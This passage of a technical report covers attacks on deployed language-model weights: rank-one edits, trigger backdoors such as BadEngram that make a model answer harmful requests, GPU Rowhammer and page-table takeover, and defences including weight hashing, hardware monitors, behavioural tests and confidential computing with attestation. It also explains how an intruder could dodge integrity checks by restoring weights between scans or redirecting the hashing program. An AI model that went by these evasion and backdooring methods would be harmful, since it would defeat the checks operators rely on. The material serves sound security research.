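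The edit is "rank-one" because the added matrix is a single column times a single row. For a matrix with 8,192 rows and columns, the attacker can describe the edit with 16,384 numbers, but applying it may change all 67 million weights, which take up 134 MB. Someone who could write to those weights through a 10 Mbit/s debug port could overwrite them in under two minutes, far less time than copying the whole model.

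The attacker also needs *k*, *C* and *v**, and therefore a working copy of the model. A copy is easy to get if the model is public or closely based on a public one. If the model is private, the attacker would probably have to steal it first.

An attacker can use the same mathematics to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger they chose. *BadEdit* (2024) calculates one change that produces the attacker's output for triggered inputs and another that protects the model's performance on ordinary ones, then adds the two. It spreads the result over several neighbouring layers to make the edit more stable.

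### A backdoor in 0.02% of the parameters

In *BadEngram*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor by further training only a small part of the model. Their main target was Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a language model that anyone can download. Like some other recent models, it contains a very large lookup table. The latest few tokens determine which entries the model fetches, and a gate determines how strongly those entries influence the rest of the calculation. *BadEngram* calls this component "gated memory", but it is part of the model, not a memory chip.

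Fogel and colleagues changed 0.019% of the model's parameters, all of them in the part that feeds table entries into the main network. They measured how often the altered model gave harmful answers that it would normally refuse to give, using two standard sets of harmful requests and a separately trained version of the attack for each:

| Test set | With the trigger | Without the trigger |
|---|---|---|
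| HarmBench | 47.8% | 0.9% |
| AdvBench | 64.0% | 0.0% |

The backdoor often failed even with the trigger, but that may not matter to someone who can resend the request. An operator who tested the model without knowing the trigger would see it refuse almost every request it should refuse.

Before attacking Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, Fogel and colleagues tested the method on a small, purpose-built model with 14.2 million parameters to find out whether and how such a backdoor works. This model chose between five tools, and the trigger made it choose the attacker's tool 96.6% of the time. When they restored the original table values or closed the gates, the rate fell to 0.32% or less, so the backdoor depended on the gated component, as intended.

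In the attack on the full model, the 0.019% amounts to at least roughly 10 million changed numbers, since the lookup table alone has about 51 billion parameters. Someone who can edit the model file can easily make such a change, but random bit flips could not produce it.

Fogel and colleagues altered the file before the victim loaded it, and did not test an attack on a running model. But the same numbers would have the same effect if an intruder wrote them into memory after loading. The models' design may help the intruder, because an operator can keep the lookup table in the server's main memory to save space on the GPU. A compromised network card with direct memory access might then be able to change table entries without reaching the GPU's memory. The attack on Qwen did not change the lookup table, but one version of the attack on the small model changed 72 rows of that model's table.

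Bit changes in memory can also weaken a model's trained refusals.

### Flipping bits without permission to write

All the targeted edits above require write access to the model. An attack called Rowhammer can change memory without that access. To start, the attacker only needs to be able to run a program on the same machine, without administrative rights.

Memory chips store each bit as an electric charge in a cell. The charge leaks away, so the chip has to refresh every row of cells many times a second. Each time a program accesses a row, it slightly disturbs the charge in the neighbouring rows. If a program accesses the same row of its own memory thousands of times before the next refresh, it may flip a bit in a neighbouring row, and that bit can be in someone else's memory.

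Researchers first described the effect publicly in 2014, in ordinary computer memory. *GPUHammer* was the first demonstration on a separate graphics card, the A6000. That card uses GDDR6, memory in chips placed around the processor, unlike the HBM inside the packages of larger AI accelerators. *GPUHammer* found that a bit would flip after about 12,300 accesses to a nearby row within one refresh period of about 22 milliseconds. The GPU could make nearly 500,000 accesses in that time.

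GDDR6 has a defence that looks for rows with unusually heavy use and refreshes their neighbours early. It can track only a few rows at once, so the attacker uses the spare accesses on many decoy rows.

To damage someone else's model, the attacker also had to get one of its weights into a vulnerable cell. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar assumed that attacker and victim took turns on the same GPU, as some cloud services allow, and that the victim used a memory manager that quickly reuses freed space. The attacker could then free the vulnerable piece of memory just before the victim requested memory. They expect the attack to fail under NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU feature, which gives each customer a separate part of the memory, and under confidential computing, which assigns a whole GPU to one customer.

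*GPUHammer* found only eight vulnerable bits, all on one card. Four papers from 2026 found many more and used them for more than causing damage. *GDDRHammer*, by Hu, Brown and colleagues, tested 25 cards. *GeForge*, by Wan, Guo and colleagues, extended the attack to the RTX 3060, a common desktop card, and Tom's Hardware gives the paper's exact counts. The other two are from the University of Toronto group behind *GPUHammer*. *GPUBreach*, by Lin, Yan and colleagues, used the flips to take over the host computer, and *GPUThor*, by Lin, Qu and colleagues, greatly increased the number of flips.

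| Attack | Cards with bit flips | Flips found, with error correction off | Control of the host computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | RTX A6000 | 8 in four memory banks | Not attempted |
| GDDRHammer | 16 of 17 RTX A6000s | 1,032 per GB on average | With the IOMMU off |
| GeForge | RTX 3060 and RTX A6000 | 1,171 and 202 | With the IOMMU off |
| GPUBreach | RTX A6000 | 45 per GB | Even with the IOMMU on |
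| GPUThor | RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000 | About 73,000 to 378,000 per GB | Even with error correction on |

On the A6000, which both papers tested, *GPUThor* reports about 150 times as many bit flips as *GDDRHammer*. Some of that increase may come from differences between individual cards, because Hu and colleagues found 17 times as many flips per gigabyte on their most vulnerable A6000 as on their least vulnerable one. *GPUThor* also reports an increase of up to 500 times, but that figure compares two different models of card.

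More than 80% of the bit flips that Hu and colleagues found went from 0 to 1. An attacker needs flips in this direction to ruin a network, because the top exponent bit of most weights is 0.

### From a flipped bit to administrator rights

Rowhammer is poorly suited to a targeted edit. The attacker can flip only vulnerable bits, usually in one direction, whereas a rank-one edit sets millions of weights to exact values. The 2026 attacks avoid this problem by flipping bits in the GPU's page tables, which record the parts of memory each program may use.

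A bit flip in a page table can make one of the attacker's own addresses point to another page table. The attacker can then write to that address to change the second table and gain access to any part of the GPU's memory. Someone who began as an ordinary user could copy another customer's model or apply a rank-one edit to it. In 100 trials by Hu and colleagues, the attack took an average of 63 seconds to get from the GPU to the host computer's memory.

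The IOMMU can block only this last step, so GDDRHammer and GeForge take over the host only when it is off. According to *GPUThor*, it is often off by default on Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux. The IOMMU does not protect the weights in the GPU's own memory, because the attacker reaches those without leaving the GPU.

GPUBreach takes over the host even with the IOMMU on. It combines control of the GPU's memory with newly discovered bugs in NVIDIA's driver, the host software that operates the GPU (Semiconductor Engineering, 2026). An operator who relies on the IOMMU therefore also has to keep the driver up to date.

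### What error correction prevents

Error-correcting code (ECC) memory stores extra bits that let the hardware check its data. The version on the A6000 appears to add one check byte to every 16 bytes of data. It can correct one wrong bit in each group and detect two, but three wrong bits can look like a single error somewhere else. The hardware then flips a fourth, correct bit and carries on with the wrong data.

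NVIDIA recommends turning on ECC to defend against Rowhammer. ECC is off by default on cards like the A6000 because its check bytes take up about 6% of the memory and slow the card down. *GPUHammer* measured a slowdown of 3% to 10% in AI work. ECC would have corrected all eight flips in that paper, because no two were close together.

*GPUThor* produced so many flips that some fell into the same 16 bytes. With ECC off, the four cards had 387 double flips and two triple ones. The paper's experiments with ECC on used only the A6000, because the cloud provider that owned the other three cards didn't offer the setting. Those experiments produced 94 double errors that the hardware detected but could not correct, and one triple error that it missed.

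Each double error stopped every program on the GPU and forced a reset. At the observed rate of about one an hour, an attacker could keep a cloud server out of service for around five and a half hours a day. The GPU also kept running for about 10 milliseconds after detecting a double error. If the IOMMU was off, this was long enough for the attacker to take over the host through a corrupted page table.

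After the triple error, the GPU didn't stop, and the attack worked even with the IOMMU on. Finding suitable bits took about four days and the final stage less than two minutes. This shows that ECC can't guarantee protection, but the evidence is one triple error in one card. The attacker also had the GPU to themselves, which makes it easier to predict where data will be in memory. ECC still makes the attack much slower. With both ECC and the IOMMU off, the whole process would take about a minute.

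The largest language models normally run on accelerators with HBM, which this work has not shown to be vulnerable. *GPUHammer* found no bit flips on an A100, which has HBM. *GPUThor* found none on an A30, which also has HBM, or on several GDDR cards, including the A10, L4, L40 and RTX 4090. But better techniques might still work on HBM accelerators, because other researchers have flipped bits in HBM2 chips with laboratory test equipment, and the error correction built into newer HBM could hide single flips from an experimenter. The cards on which the attack works are popular in workstations, available from cloud providers, and able to run small or medium-sized models.

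### Checking the file and checking the memory

The simplest way to detect a changed model is to sign the model file. The developer calculates a hash of the file and signs it, and the serving software refuses to load a file that doesn't match. This would catch even a one-bit change made after signing. Fogel and colleagues provide a program that checks a model's integrity before loading. The check has to cover the whole model, because their attack left the conventional parts of the network unchanged, and an operator who verified only those parts would find nothing wrong.

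A signature can't reveal a backdoor that was already in the model when the developer signed it. It also can't detect changes made after the model is loaded, because Rowhammer and direct memory access alter the copy in memory and leave the file on disk unchanged. Attestation that measures software only at startup also misses these later changes.

An operator can find those changes by repeatedly hashing the weights in memory while the model runs. Reading the 140 GB model once, as the hardware does for each token, takes about 70 milliseconds. A check every minute would therefore use about 0.1% of the hardware's time, provided that it can calculate the hash as fast as it reads the weights.

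Checking a random sample takes even less work, but is more likely to miss a small change. The 140 GB model can be divided into 70,000 blocks of 2 MB each. A rank-one edit of the 134 MB matrix would affect about 67 blocks, and a random sample of 1,000 would include at least one of them about 62% of the time. A single flipped bit affects only one block, which the same sample would include 1.4% of the time.

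Repeated hashing can miss changes that are undone between checks. Suppose an intruder edits the weights, waits five seconds for a particular request, and then restores them. A check at a random moment in each minute would have about a one-in-twelve chance of catching this. If the checks ran at regular times, an intruder who knew the schedule could avoid them altogether.

The hashing program must also read the same weights the model is using. An intruder who controls the GPU's page tables could direct the program to an unaltered copy while the model uses the altered one. And a hash of the weights would not detect changes to the system prompt, the stored conversations or the serving program, any of which an intruder could alter instead.

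### Monitoring the hardware

A GPU with ECC counts the errors it corrects, so a sudden increase may warn administrators of a Rowhammer attack. *GPUThor* reports that the counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors. Administrators might also watch for the GPU replacing damaged rows, but the paper reports that a triple error doesn't trigger a replacement. ECC can't detect an edit made through an ordinary write, because the hardware calculates new check bits for whatever data it receives.

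Other monitors look at how the model behaves inside. BARE-AI, which Rahaman and colleagues presented in October 2026, would add small counters to an AI accelerator to record statistics about each layer's outputs, such as how many are close to zero and how widely they vary. A small classifier on the chip compares these with a profile of the unaltered model. If it detects an attack, the system identifies the layers that have changed most and looks for abnormal weights in them, using

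*z* = (*w* − *μ*) / *σ*

Here *w* is the weight, and *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of the layer's original weights. If *z* is too far from zero, the system resets the weight to *μ*. In a layer with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.02, a weight changed to 32,768 has a *z* of about 1.6 million, which the system easily detects.

In tests with several types of bit-flip attack, BARE-AI's detection accuracy reached 98% on image models and ranged from 74% to 95% on language models. Repairs restored almost all of the image models' accuracy but only part of the language models', because a reset weight gets an average value rather than its original one. Rahaman and colleagues estimate that the monitor would add less than 4% to the chip's area and make each answer take about 10% longer.

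The detection results come from imitating the counters in software on a GPU, and the hardware costs come from a chip design, so they don't show how a finished chip would perform. False alarms could also be a problem. If the monitor raised one on 5% of normal requests, a service that handles a million requests a day would have 50,000 false alarms, although the operator could wait for several in a row before acting.

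A targeted edit would probably be harder to detect than the flips in these tests. If a rank-one edit changes a weight from 0.010 to 0.012 in the example layer, *z* rises only from 0.5 to 0.6, so the repair step would leave it in place. The formula is also designed to keep the outputs for ordinary inputs almost unchanged, and the counters measure those outputs. The monitor might detect a change when the chosen subject or trigger appears, but by then the model is already producing the attacker's answer.

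BARE-AI can detect changes made after loading, and Rowhammer shouldn't affect the monitor, which needs only a few kilobytes of a different kind of memory inside the chip. But trusted firmware controls the monitor's settings, and Rahaman and colleagues accept that an attacker who compromises that firmware can access them. The monitor may therefore offer little protection against an intruder who already controls the machine's lowest layers.

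### Testing the model's answers

Behavioural tests check a model's answers to questions, so they require no access to the hardware. They detect crude damage easily. A network whose accuracy has fallen from 71% to 0.08% will fail almost any test within a few questions.

A backdoor is much harder to find this way. If it affects a proportion *p* of the test questions, the chance that at least one of *n* questions reveals it is

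1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

In *BadEngram*'s small model, the backdoor activated on 0.1% of inputs that didn't contain the trigger. A test of 1,000 such inputs would have about a 63% chance of activating it at least once, but the tester would still have to distinguish that activation from the model's ordinary mistakes. The tester would have no realistic chance of guessing the trigger, because it was six tokens long and a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 1.6 × 10²⁸ possible sequences of that length.

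An edit that affects one subject is easier to find if the tester knows which subjects matter. A hospital could regularly ask its model about chest pain and other emergencies, and such questions would probably have caught the dangerous answer in Eclypsium's demonstration. The tester could detect smaller changes by also comparing the probabilities the model assigns to each token with those from a trusted copy, because an edit may shift the probabilities slightly even where the answer stays the same. Rounding differences between machines limit the precision of this comparison.

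To detect a change made after loading, the tester has to query the copy that users are using. In the hospital example, a developer who tests the model on the developer's own computers learns nothing about the copy in the data-centre firm's memory. The test questions should look like ordinary requests, since an intruder who can recognise them could restore the original weights until the test is over.

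## How confidential computing keeps the administrator out

Confidential computing is designed to let the data-centre firm in the hospital example keep operating the machine without being able to read or change the model. The model runs in an isolated area called a trusted execution environment.

NVIDIA has published a design meant to let a developer install a proprietary model on a customer's premises and keep exclusive control of the weights. NVIDIA considers theft of the weights by the infrastructure's owner the biggest risk for model developers. The model therefore arrives encrypted, and a key service releases the key only after the hardware has proved what it is running. *Hardware-Enabled Security* (Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, describes a similar sequence for cloud servers, including a prototype that runs an encrypted model on sample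 health data. According to the draft, the protection holds only if the platform is up to date and its configuration has passed attestation.

### Delivering the model and starting the virtual machine

The developer builds and signs a guest image, which contains all the software for the virtual machine that will run the model. According to NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, the developer also encrypts the model files and gives the key to a key-management service, along with a policy that sets the conditions for releasing it. An administrator at the data centre can copy, delete or withhold the encrypted files, and can estimate from their size how many weights the model has.

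The administrator then starts the image as a confidential virtual machine. NVIDIA's GPUs can't run in confidential mode without one, so the server needs a main processor with a suitable isolation feature, such as Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP. The processor encrypts each confidential virtual machine's private data in main memory with a temporary key unique to that machine. Someone who reads that memory through the hypervisor gets only encrypted data. Pattern Labs and Anthropic add that breakpoints, traces and other debugging functions don't work inside the protected area.

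The processor also treats attached devices as untrusted. A network card can use DMA only on memory that the virtual machine has marked as shared. An attack like Eclypsium's, in which a DPU changed a model's weights, should therefore fail against weights in private memory.

The administrator still decides whether the virtual machine runs and which devices it gets. They can also start a different image, such as one that copies the weights to a disk, but it would fail attestation and never receive the key.

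### Starting the GPU in confidential mode

A setting stored on a small memory chip beside the GPU turns confidential mode on or off. Nertney (2023), in *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100*, explains that administrators can change this setting from the host or through the BMC. The change takes effect only after a reset, and the GPU blocks access to its memory until it has erased the contents. An administrator who turns confidential mode off therefore interrupts the service and gets access only to erased memory.

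NVIDIA publishes little about the components that enforce these rules. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a study by IBM and Ohio State University presented at the MLSys conference in 2026, worked out much of the design by monitoring the software that communicates with an H100 and comparing the results with NVIDIA's patents. They describe four main components:

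- The Foundation Security Processor checks the signature on the GPU's firmware before starting it.
- The GPU System Processor manages the GPU and negotiates encryption keys with the virtual machine.
- The Secure Processor, called SEC2, appears to set up the protected memory and produce the attestation report. It also erases memory that programs no longer need.
- Copy engines move data in and out of the GPU, and encrypt or decrypt it on the way.

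The GPU starts these processors in a chain, so each runs only after its firmware has passed a signature check. If an administrator tries to install altered firmware, the GPU will not run it. Old firmware with a genuine signature may still start, but the attestation report shows its version.

The GPU then does most of its work in a compute protected region, a part of its memory that the host can't read over PCIe. Once a computing core has used this region, the GPU stops it from accessing memory outside it. The copy engines can move data out, but they encrypt it first. These rules are meant to stop an administrator from reading the region and a faulty program from writing its contents somewhere readable.

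A firewall also hides most of the GPU's control registers from the host. To test it, Gu and colleagues read the whole 16 MB register space four bytes at a time, which took about 4.2 million reads in each mode:

| Result of the read | Ordinary mode | Confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| A non-zero value | 7.94% | 0.02% |
| Zero | About 11.8% | 99.78% |
| An error | 80.25% | 0.19% |

A zero can mean that the firewall blocked the read, that the address has no register, or that the register's value happens to be zero, so the 99.78% doesn't measure how many registers the firewall blocks. The fall in non-zero values from about 333,000 to 1,042, or 99.7%, is better evidence because the reads that now return zero used to return information. No public documentation explains what all the remaining registers do, and Gu and colleagues ask NVIDIA to say why they need to stay readable.

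A debug port could bypass a firewall on PCIe, so the GPU has to close that route separately. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) states that the GPU disables JTAG access in confidential mode. It also limits the BMC to basic information about the card's health and turns off performance counters, because they could give clues about what a program is doing. Developers who need the counters can use a separate mode that leaves them on.

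This lock on the debug port is a setting rather than a permanent fuse, so it works only if the chip enforces the setting. Plin's laser attack on a much simpler chip shows that this enforcement can fail. The register scan used PCIe rather than JTAG, so it doesn't test the lock. Disabling the GPU's port doesn't affect the debug ports on the server's main processor, BMC or DPU, each of which needs its own lock.

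### Agreeing on keys and moving the data

The virtual machine and the GPU now have to exchange secrets over a PCIe connection that the administrator can monitor. They begin with a Diffie–Hellman key exchange. In its simplest form, both sides use the same public numbers *g* and *p*. The GPU driver in the virtual machine chooses a secret number *a*, and the GPU chooses a secret number *b*. They send each other

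*A* = *g*ᵃ mod *p*  and  *B* = *g*ᵇ mod *p*

where "mod *p*" means the remainder after division by *p*. Each side then raises the number it received to the power of its own secret:

*Bᵃ* mod *p* = *Aᵇ* mod *p*

For example, if *g* is 5, *p* is 23, *a* is 6 and *b* is 15, the two sides send 8 and 19, and both calculate the shared secret 2. Real systems use numbers so large that someone who records both messages can't feasibly work out the secret.

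The exchange alone does not show who is at the other end. An administrator who controls the connection could pose as the GPU to the driver and as the driver to the GPU, then read everything that passes between them. The driver therefore needs a certificate signed by NVIDIA to prove the GPU's identity.

The two sides derive all their session keys from the shared secret. Gu and colleagues counted six keys for the GPU System Processor, six for SEC2 and 32 for the eight copy engines. Each direction of traffic has its own keys, and ordinary programs use different keys from the core of the operating system.

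The GPU can't read the virtual machine's private memory, so the two exchange data through a shared buffer that the host can also read. The driver encrypts the weights in private memory before placing them in the buffer. The GPU then copies and decrypts them inside its protected region. Results return the same way.

AES-GCM with a 256-bit key encrypts each message and adds a tag that lets the receiver detect any change. It combines the key with a counter that goes up after every message, so identical data looks different each time. The receiver keeps its own count, so if an administrator records a message and sends it again, the counts no longer match and the GPU rejects it. The administrator can still destroy messages and see how much data passes and when.

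These encrypted transfers would give the Hermes attack only unreadable data. The firewall is meant to block copying from the GPU's memory over PCIe, as in TunnelS.

When a model is too large for one GPU, the GPUs that share it exchange data over NVIDIA's NVLink. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, NVLink traffic between H100s is unencrypted in the eight-GPU mode, but the newer Blackwell GPUs encrypt it. This traffic would normally consist mostly of intermediate values, not weights, but it still needs protection because the scan-chain attacks used such values to calculate the weights. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes a protected area that extends to all 72 GPUs in a Vera Rubin rack.

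### Attestation and the release of the key

The developer needs evidence that all these protections are on before releasing the key. Attestation provides it as follows:

1. A verifier sends the virtual machine a nonce, a random number for a single use.
2. Software in the virtual machine collects signed evidence from the main processor and the GPU, along with measurements of the guest image. The evidence includes the nonce.
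3. The verifier checks the signatures and compares the measurements with the values in the developer's policy.
4. The key service confirms the identity of the requester and the verifier's result, then sends the key to the virtual machine over a secure channel.
5. The virtual machine decrypts the model, loads it into the GPU and starts accepting requests.

The GPU's evidence depends on a private key that NVIDIA burns into each chip's fuses. Nertney says NVIDIA destroys all other copies of this key during manufacturing. The GPU combines its fused secret with measurements of its firmware to create an attestation key, which it uses to sign the report. A chain of certificates links the attestation key to NVIDIA.

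The report contains up to 64 measurements, each a hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. If *m*ᵢ is a measurement and *R*ᵢ is the set of acceptable values for it, the verifier accepts the report only if

*m*ᵢ ∈ *R*ᵢ for every *i* that the policy covers,

the signature is valid, the nonce is the one it sent, and NVIDIA has not revoked any of the certificates. A single unexpected value is enough for a refusal. The verifier also refuses a machine whose security features are off.

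An administrator can relay messages between the virtual machine and the verifier but can't usefully change them. Replaying old evidence fails because it contains the wrong nonce. If the administrator forwards the nonce to a genuine machine elsewhere, only that machine should be able to use the resulting key.

An easier route is to change the policy that sets which software the verifier accepts. Someone who can edit that policy could add the measurements of an image that copies the weights to an ordinary disk. The image would then pass every check, and the service would release the key to it. NVIDIA describes the developer uploading the key to a service on the customer's premises. If the data-centre firm administers both that service and the servers, it could obtain the model even if the cryptography is sound.

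The developer can avoid this by controlling the policy or having a third party control it. NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* describes one tested version that uses products from the security company Fortanix for attestation and key management, but it allows other products. If a remote key service fails, though, the hospital may be unable to restart its model.

In NVIDIA's design, the virtual machine decrypts the weights in the main processor's protected memory, re-encrypts them with a session key and sends them to the GPU. The weights are therefore readable in two protected areas, and an attacker who breaks the main processor's protection doesn't need to break the GPU's. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an alternative in which only the accelerator can obtain the key. The main processor would pass on the encrypted weights without being able to read them, so its software would not need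 protection to keep the weights secret.

### Readable weights in the GPU's memory

The weights stay unencrypted in the GPU's HBM while the model runs, and access controls keep the administrator from reading them.

The main processor needs to encrypt its memory because someone can unplug a memory module or fit an interposer beneath it. HBM is inside the GPU package, so its connections are much harder to reach. Leaving HBM unencrypted also lets the GPU read the weights at full speed for every token, but anyone who gets around the access controls immediately has usable weights.

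According to Gu and colleagues, the protection does not cover attackers who open the GPU package to tap its HBM, which they consider technically difficult and likely to destroy the chip. Most attackers would find it more practical to exploit a flaw in the GPU's firmware or firewall, because the attack might work remotely and on every GPU of the same type.

When the virtual machine shuts down, the GPU deletes the session keys and erases its memory before the next customer can use it. This stops that customer from reading conversations left in the KV cache, but it doesn't clear finished conversations while the service is running.

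### What the host can still observe

Gu and colleagues examined six ways in which data passes between the virtual machine and the GPU. They did not recover any weights or prompts, but they found information that the host could read or alter:

- **Management commands.** The driver encrypts the contents of its commands to the GPU System Processor but not the surrounding queue information. Someone who controls the host can follow the queue and sometimes infer the type of command. They may also be able to make the GPU skip commands, repeat them or run them in a different order.
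- **Small memory transfers.** Over the life of one virtual machine, the team timed 4,394 transfers between the main processor and the GPU System Processor. Transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than those of 8 to 256 bytes, so timing can reveal their approximate size.
- **Memory errors.** The GPU encrypts its error reports, but the host can see when a new one arrives. Errors are rare, so this reveals little.
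- **Shared memory management.** Part of the queue that prepares this system is neither encrypted nor signed. An attacker might redirect it to different commands, but SEC2 should reject any without a valid signature.
- **Memory erasure.** The driver signs its erasure commands but doesn't encrypt them, so the host can read them. The signal that erasure has finished has no protection, because SEC2 can decrypt data but not encrypt it. An attacker may be able to alter the signal.
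- **CUDA.** Programs use this NVIDIA software to run calculations on the GPU, and it also transfers the weights and users' data. Much of it is closed-source, so Gu and colleagues could see it requesting the right kinds of keys but couldn't confirm that it protected everything.

The last item leaves an important gap because CUDA handles the data an attacker would most want. Gu and colleagues conclude in their conference slides that the system secures bulk data but "not always the context around it". For the weights, that conclusion depends partly on how NVIDIA's closed software is supposed to work. The experiments used a single H100, so they don't cover Blackwell or the connections between GPUs.

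Queue activity and timing alone are far from enough to copy a model. If an attacker can also reorder commands, that may be more serious, because confidential computing is supposed to protect a program's integrity as well as its secrets. Gu and colleagues recommend encrypting the queue information and making the timing less revealing. They reported all their findings to NVIDIA.

### Whom the design trusts

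Confidential computing doesn't remove the need for trust, but it divides that trust among several parties. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* sets out the division for a proprietary model on a customer's machines:

| Party | Trusted to | Not trusted with |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Define the approved software and protect the model | The customer's infrastructure, stored data or operational logs |
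| Data owner, such as the hospital | Decide what data may enter and what the service may keep | Unencrypted weights, model keys or the model's internals |
| Platform operator, such as the data-centre firm | Keep the machine available and start the software correctly | Unencrypted weights, model keys or decrypted memory |
| Supplier of the confidential-computing software | Implement protection, measurements and key release correctly, and supply patches | Model keys, unless it also runs the key service |
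| Application developer | Handle prompts, permissions and logs by the data owner's rules | Model keys or unencrypted weights |
| Key-release authority | Enforce the policy and keep records | Administration of the host or virtual machine, by default |
| User | Supply permitted inputs | The model's internals or administrative control |

The division of roles in the table works only if different people hold them. A company that acts as both platform operator and key-release authority combines powers that the division is meant to separate.

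Everyone has to trust the chip makers, although the table has no separate row for them. NVIDIA signs the GPU's firmware, certifies the GPU's identity and publishes the measurements that the verifier checks against. Intel or AMD has a similar role for the main processor. A stolen firmware-signing key or a serious mistake at one of these companies could undermine the protection for many customers at once.

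The hospital also takes a risk that the model developer doesn't, because the developer supplies the guest image, which has to read the patients' data to process it. Attestation can prove that the approved image is running, but not that the image is harmless. NVIDIA suggests source-code review or an outside audit for sensitive uses. Network restrictions can also help, because an image that secretly collects patient data still has to send it out.

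The next table combines these exclusions with the threats that Nertney and Mandakolathur and Gu and colleagues discuss.

| Attack | Within the stated protection? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the model file from disk | Yes | The file stays encrypted |
| Reading the virtual machine's memory from the host | Yes | The main processor isolates and encrypts it |
| Reading the GPU's memory through PCIe, JTAG or the BMC | Yes | The GPU blocks these routes in confidential mode |
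| Replaying old messages or attestation evidence | Yes | Counters and nonces expose the repetition |
| Installing altered GPU firmware | Yes | The GPU checks signatures and reports measurements |
| Fitting an interposer to PCIe or main memory | Unclear | NVIDIA's documents differ |
| Opening the GPU's package to read HBM | No | NVIDIA excludes sophisticated physical attacks |
| Measuring emissions or other side channels | No | NVIDIA excludes side channels |
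| Taking over the key-release administrator's account | No | The intruder can change who receives the key |
| Exploiting a flaw in the software that runs the model | No | That software is inside the protected area |
| Switching off the machine or its network | No | The platform operator controls both |

The sources disagree significantly about interposers. Nertney and Mandakolathur list protection against interposers on PCIe and main memory as a goal, and say the protection covers basic physical attacks. *Trust & Threat Model* excludes physical attacks and makes no exception for simple ones. A developer whose model will be in someone else's building should follow *Trust & Threat Model*, the more cautious document, because technicians there can open the server.

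Turning off the performance counters removes one side channel, but encrypting the PCIe traffic doesn't stop electromagnetic emissions like those *BarraCUDA* and *Kraken* measured.

### The cost in speed

Encryption slows inference, but how much depends heavily on the workload. NVIDIA advertises inference performance of up to 98% of normal. Its test used a version of Qwen3.5 with 397 billion weights, running on Blackwell Ultra GPUs and handling 4 to 256 requests at once. Across 14 combinations of load and prompt length, tokens generated per second fell by 1.0% to 7.5%. The average fall was about 3.9%, which leaves about 96% of normal performance, so the advertised 98% is close to the best results.

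In their paper on CloakLM, Jain and colleagues put the latency added by confidential computing, meaning the extra delay a user experiences, at 10% to 20%. NVIDIA's headline results measure the total output of a busy server. Both figures can be right, because they measure different quantities and the overhead varies with the workload.

NVIDIA gives two main causes. The driver needs extra time to start each piece of work securely, and encrypted data moves more slowly between the main processor and the GPU. The relative slowdown is roughly

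[*nc* + *D*(1/*r*ₑ − 1/*r*)] / *t*

Here *n* is the number of pieces of work, *c* is the extra time to start each one, and *D* is the amount of data transferred. *r*ₑ and *r* are the encrypted and ordinary transfer rates, and *t* is the normal running time. The formula assumes that the GPU waits for all transfers, so it overstates the slowdown if the GPU can compute during them.

If secure starts add a total of 1 millisecond to a calculation, they slow a 10-millisecond calculation by 10% but a 50-millisecond one by only 2%. Longer prompts can therefore reduce the relative slowdown by giving the GPU more work at a time. With 32 requests at once, NVIDIA measured a loss of 6.3% for prompts of 1,024 tokens and 1.0% for prompts of 8,192. With four requests, however, the longer prompts had the greater loss.

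Transfer speed matters most when a service keeps moving data in and out of the GPU. Early H100 systems could send encrypted data at about 4 GB/s, while the PCIe connection has a maximum of 63 GB/s. At those speeds, reloading a 4.6 GiB conversation context from main memory would take about 1.2 seconds instead of 0.08. A service that keeps its contexts in HBM avoids this delay. Loading a 140 GB model would take at least 35 seconds instead of about two, but the service only does this when it starts.

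With a compatible main processor, newer Blackwell GPUs can reduce the transfer overhead by encrypting the PCIe link directly, which avoids copying data through the shared buffer. NVIDIA's benchmark also used serving software modified to reduce the overhead of confidential mode, so an operator with older software may see a larger slowdown. The post lists the delay before the first token, which chatbot users would notice, among its measurements but leaves it out of the results table.

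### An open standard for releasing weights

Developers who supply models to many customers need a common way to state the conditions for releasing a key. In September 2026, the confidential-computing company OPAQUE released the Weight Custody Manifest for this purpose. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* describes it as a preview of a specification, with software for developers and a public set of tests.

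The manifest lets a developer specify where software may decrypt the weights. As in NVIDIA's design, a key service sends a single-use challenge and checks the evidence that comes back. The evidence also includes a transport key generated for that launch. The service uses the transport key to encrypt the decryption key, so an administrator who intercepts the reply can't read it.

The developer can withdraw access if the conditions change. This should prevent the service from releasing the key again, but a running model has already received it. To stop that model, the approved software would also have to check its permission regularly and shut down when the developer withdraws it.

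All 91 public tests pass, but they check only the logic of the protocol. They use made-up certificates and skip the cryptographic verification of GPUs. The public demonstration runs the key service and the model's software in the same ordinary program, with a placeholder instead of a real key. Neither the tests nor the demonstration shows that a particular server will keep the weights secret.

OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers in two commercial clouds. Two independent builds of its software produced identical output across 5,948 files. Identical builds help outsiders confirm that the published program matches its source code, but any mistake in that code would appear in both builds. A developer who wants to rely on the manifest still has to test it on the hardware the customer will use.

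Even a correct test on real hardware does not rule out forgery, because the key service recognises a genuine machine by its signature. An attacker who extracts the signing key can produce evidence that passes the same checks. Researchers have extracted such keys in physical attacks, including TEE.fail, and OPAQUE acknowledges that its standard does not solve this problem.

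## Physical and cryptographic attacks on confidential computing

The attacks that extract attestation keys exploit the deterministic encryption that server processors use for main memory. Writing the same value to the same address always produces the same ciphertext (the scrambled data that the memory chip stores), so someone who monitors the memory bus can recognise repeated values without the encryption key.

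Suppose a program stores either 0 or 1 at one address, and the processor encrypts 0 there as C2 and 1 as 6F. If the program writes 1, 0, 1, 1, an observer sees 6F, C2, 6F, 6F. The observer can tell that the first, third and fourth values are the same, but not which ciphertext means 1. An observer who knows that the program always starts by writing 1 can read the whole sequence. An attacker who can make a program handle known values can build a dictionary that matches ciphertexts to values.

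Intel's server processors use a method called AES-XTS, which encrypts 16 bytes at a time:

*C* = *E*_K(*P* ⊕ *T*) ⊕ *T*

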